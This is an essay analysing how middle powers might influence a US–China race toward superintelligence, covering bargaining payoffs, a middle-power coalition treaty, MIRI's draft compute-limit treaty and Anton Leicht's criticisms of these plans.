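A rapid lead by one power would end the third's leverage, because the winner would have no rival whose offers it needed to match. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* argues that once AI has automated most AI research, the best AI will also improve fastest, so the leader's advantage can only grow. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a decisive advantage could turn a world of independent states into a hierarchy.

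This makes exploitation less attractive than it looked with the original numbers. A rent of 10 could mean 1 a year for ten years. If one power took a lead the other could not close after four years, the third would collect only 4, no more than it would have earned over ten years under an agreement that prevented such a lead. Mediating would then give up nothing, and would need to raise the chance of an agreement by only 3.3 percentage points. A government that did not care about safety might instead respond to the same risk by selling as much as possible while it could.

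### Could deliberate division pay?

A third party can sometimes divide two distrustful rivals with very little effort, as in the stag hunt, but it may not want to. With the invented values, each agreement it prevented would preserve 6 in rent but expose it to 15 in expected damage, a net loss of 9 even if dividing the rivals took no effort.

The third could gain more from division if it thought the agreement would reduce the risk by less than 0.6 percentage points, because so small a reduction would be worth less to it than the rent. Division could also benefit a ruler who collected the rent personally while the public bore the disaster. If he counted only a tenth of the damage, he would value the agreement's safety at 1.5 and the rent at 6. The rulers in Acemoglu's model of divide and rule had similar motives.

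The agreement might also seriously harm the third, for example if Washington and Beijing used safety rules to divide the AI market between them and exclude everyone else. Suppose this cost the third its whole rent of 10 and another 10 in lost trade, while saving it 15 in expected damage. It would then be 5 worse off than with no agreement. An agreement that reduced the risk but left it the rent of 4 would make it 9 better off than with none, so it would do better to try to change the terms than to wreck the talks.

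Kissinger profited from the hostility between Moscow and Beijing but did not want a war between them. A third AI pole could likewise want the other two powers to compete for its business and cooperate against disasters. But suspicion stirred up over trade could spread to safety, where each side has to believe the other is keeping its promises.

### The Vassal's Wager and the coalition

Both roles discussed so far leave the decision about AI to the two powers. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* argues that a middle power acting alone is unlikely to be able to compete with them or make them stop. It describes one remaining strategy, siding with one superpower and hoping that it wins, which it calls the "Vassal's Wager."

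For the wager to succeed, the patron has to develop superintelligence first, keep it under control and avoid a ruinous war. It also has to respect its ally afterwards, when the ally can no longer force it to. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chances of these four things are 50, 80, 80 and 70 per cent, each given the ones before. The wager then has about a 22 per cent chance of success.

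Chatham House, a British think tank, cites the Emirates as an example of a better bargain, calling it "a valued partner, not a vassal state." But this example shows only that an ally can do well while the United States still wants something from it, and the wager is about what happens after that.

Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, have proposed that middle powers form a coalition to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence. Forethought's plan would use some of the same leverage to get access to superintelligence. The coalition's treaty would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. Until then, countries could sign without giving up much or openly confronting a superpower.

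The population requirement is harder to meet. The European Union, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have well over a fifth of world GDP but only about 9 per cent of the world's people. Adding India would meet the requirement.

Treaty members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. If a country crossed agreed limits on dangerous research, all members would respond together, first with tighter export controls and targeted sanctions, then with broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could treat the research as an imminent threat comparable to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

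The plan can start without either superpower. Its supporters hope that trade restrictions would make staying out increasingly expensive, until each superpower could badly weaken the other by joining. The coalition would then resemble a third AI pole that used its position to force an agreement and did not claim to be neutral.

The obvious danger is that middle powers would be threatening two nuclear-armed countries. Suppose the sanctions raised the chance of an agreement by 20 percentage points, which is worth 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 to a coalition member. If a war would also be a loss of 1,000, the member could accept at most 0.18 percentage points of added war risk, even if the sanctions had no downside for it. A government that put the risk of an AI disaster at 20 per cent, and thought an agreement would cut it to 5 per cent, would value the agreement at 144 and could accept almost 3 percentage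 points of added war risk. Disagreements about the coalition may therefore come mainly from different estimates of how likely the disaster is.

One critic of the plan objected that a superpower that expected superintelligence within two to five years would accept enormous economic losses to build it first. Washington could also offer members separate deals to leave. A defender suggested heavy penalties for leaving, and argued that a government would be hard to bribe if it expected superintelligence to destroy its country's independence even in the best case. That is plausible for a government that firmly believes this, but the treaty would probably need many less convinced governments to meet its thresholds.

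### MIRI's treaty led by the two powers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that also wants to halt the development of superintelligence, would start with the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that makes the two powers the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit states with significant power or particular leverage over AI.

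The draft limits the amount of computation that developers may use to train a model, which it measures in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations.

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

The ban would cover models well short of superintelligence, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

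The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a developer could match a run at the upper limit with a run at the lower limit, which needs no approval.

Inspectors would visit data centres, and governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their own intelligence services. These checks would be far more intrusive than the inspections Khrushchev refused. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, and they propose to build up to it in stages. Under another plan, which Axios' *First look* (2026) described in July, the two powers would agree to a "verified slowdown" that would spread the development of superintelligence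 over perhaps a decade.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the treaty to wartime alliances between enemies, such as the one between China's Nationalists and Communists, who suspended a civil war to fight Japan. Such alliances don't require a mediator, since the common threat brings the rivals together. But states rarely doubted that an invading army was dangerous, while many powerful people still doubt that superintelligence would be. *The Coalition* acknowledges that the threat may not yet be clear enough.

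Third countries still matter in MIRI's plan because they could break it. Scher and colleagues think an agreement between the two powers without enforcement elsewhere would last only until the next country caught up, probably in a couple of years. A third AI pole could therefore ask for something in return for signing. But holding out for better terms would be risky, because the treaty provides for sanctions against countries that stay out and, as a last resort, allows members to disrupt their AI projects.

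### Leicht's criticism and the replies

In January 2026, Anton Leicht argued in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that middle powers can do little to influence how American and Chinese companies develop AI. The European Union has repeatedly delayed parts of its AI Act, and he expects companies to call on the US government whenever a rule becomes burdensome. He sees no way Washington would let another country dictate its AI policy. He considers the coalition proposal an honest account of what it would take to stop superintelligence, but calls it an "all-in strategy with no off-ramps" in which members would gain a lot by leaving.

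Leicht also thinks such efforts do harm, because they make safety look like a foreign attempt to control American companies and ask middle powers to use scarce leverage on a global cause. In terms of the payoff comparison, he thinks *m* is close to zero and *f* may be negative. If pressing the two powers lowered a country's standing by 0.5 instead of raising it by 0.5, it would have to raise the chance of an agreement by about 17 percentage points to be worthwhile. However, he mostly criticizes rules and threats, and his argument is weaker against a country that offers help both powers want.

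He would rather see middle powers protect themselves against the misuse of AI and against economic decline. If they became strong enough, he thinks, they might eventually serve as "a real third center of gravity". He also warns that neglecting them could be dangerous, because a desperate country with a key position in the chip industry might try to halt AI development, even if it ruined itself in the process.

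The working paper *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines what these governments have enacted on assessing serious risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses and reporting incidents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of these four areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the European Union legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

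These findings mostly support Leicht's view that current rules are weak. Schwab and colleagues are more hopeful, concluding that middle powers can close many gaps at home before any international agreement and can build the practical machinery such an agreement would need. They also cite a disagreement over how far European rules reach. One researcher argues that companies can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork. Another replies that the EU's safety code applies to the model itself, and that building separate versions would be expensive enough to make the code a global standard.

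Others think middle powers should combine. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* argues that India, France and Japan should exploit the rivalry by pooling resources, so that they could credibly threaten to switch suppliers and demand better terms. Two analysts quoted in GZERO Media's *Stuck in the middle?* are more cautious. James Lewis points out that middle powers often disagree, and Emma Ashford thinks they do best on narrow issues where they avoid confronting the two powers. Resistance can be costly, as it was for Canada. After trade talks collapsed in August 2026, Washington put a 50 per cent tariff on at least $20 billion of Canadian goods, and Ottawa matched it.

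Leicht has since moved closer to the idea of combining. In an interview summarised by Tom Reed, he says allied democracies should build their own frontier models, for about $500 billion over four years. This might give them real influence over the two powers, but it would add a competitor to the race. Washington and Beijing would have to negotiate with the new developer over its own AI, and could hardly accept it as an impartial inspector of theirs.
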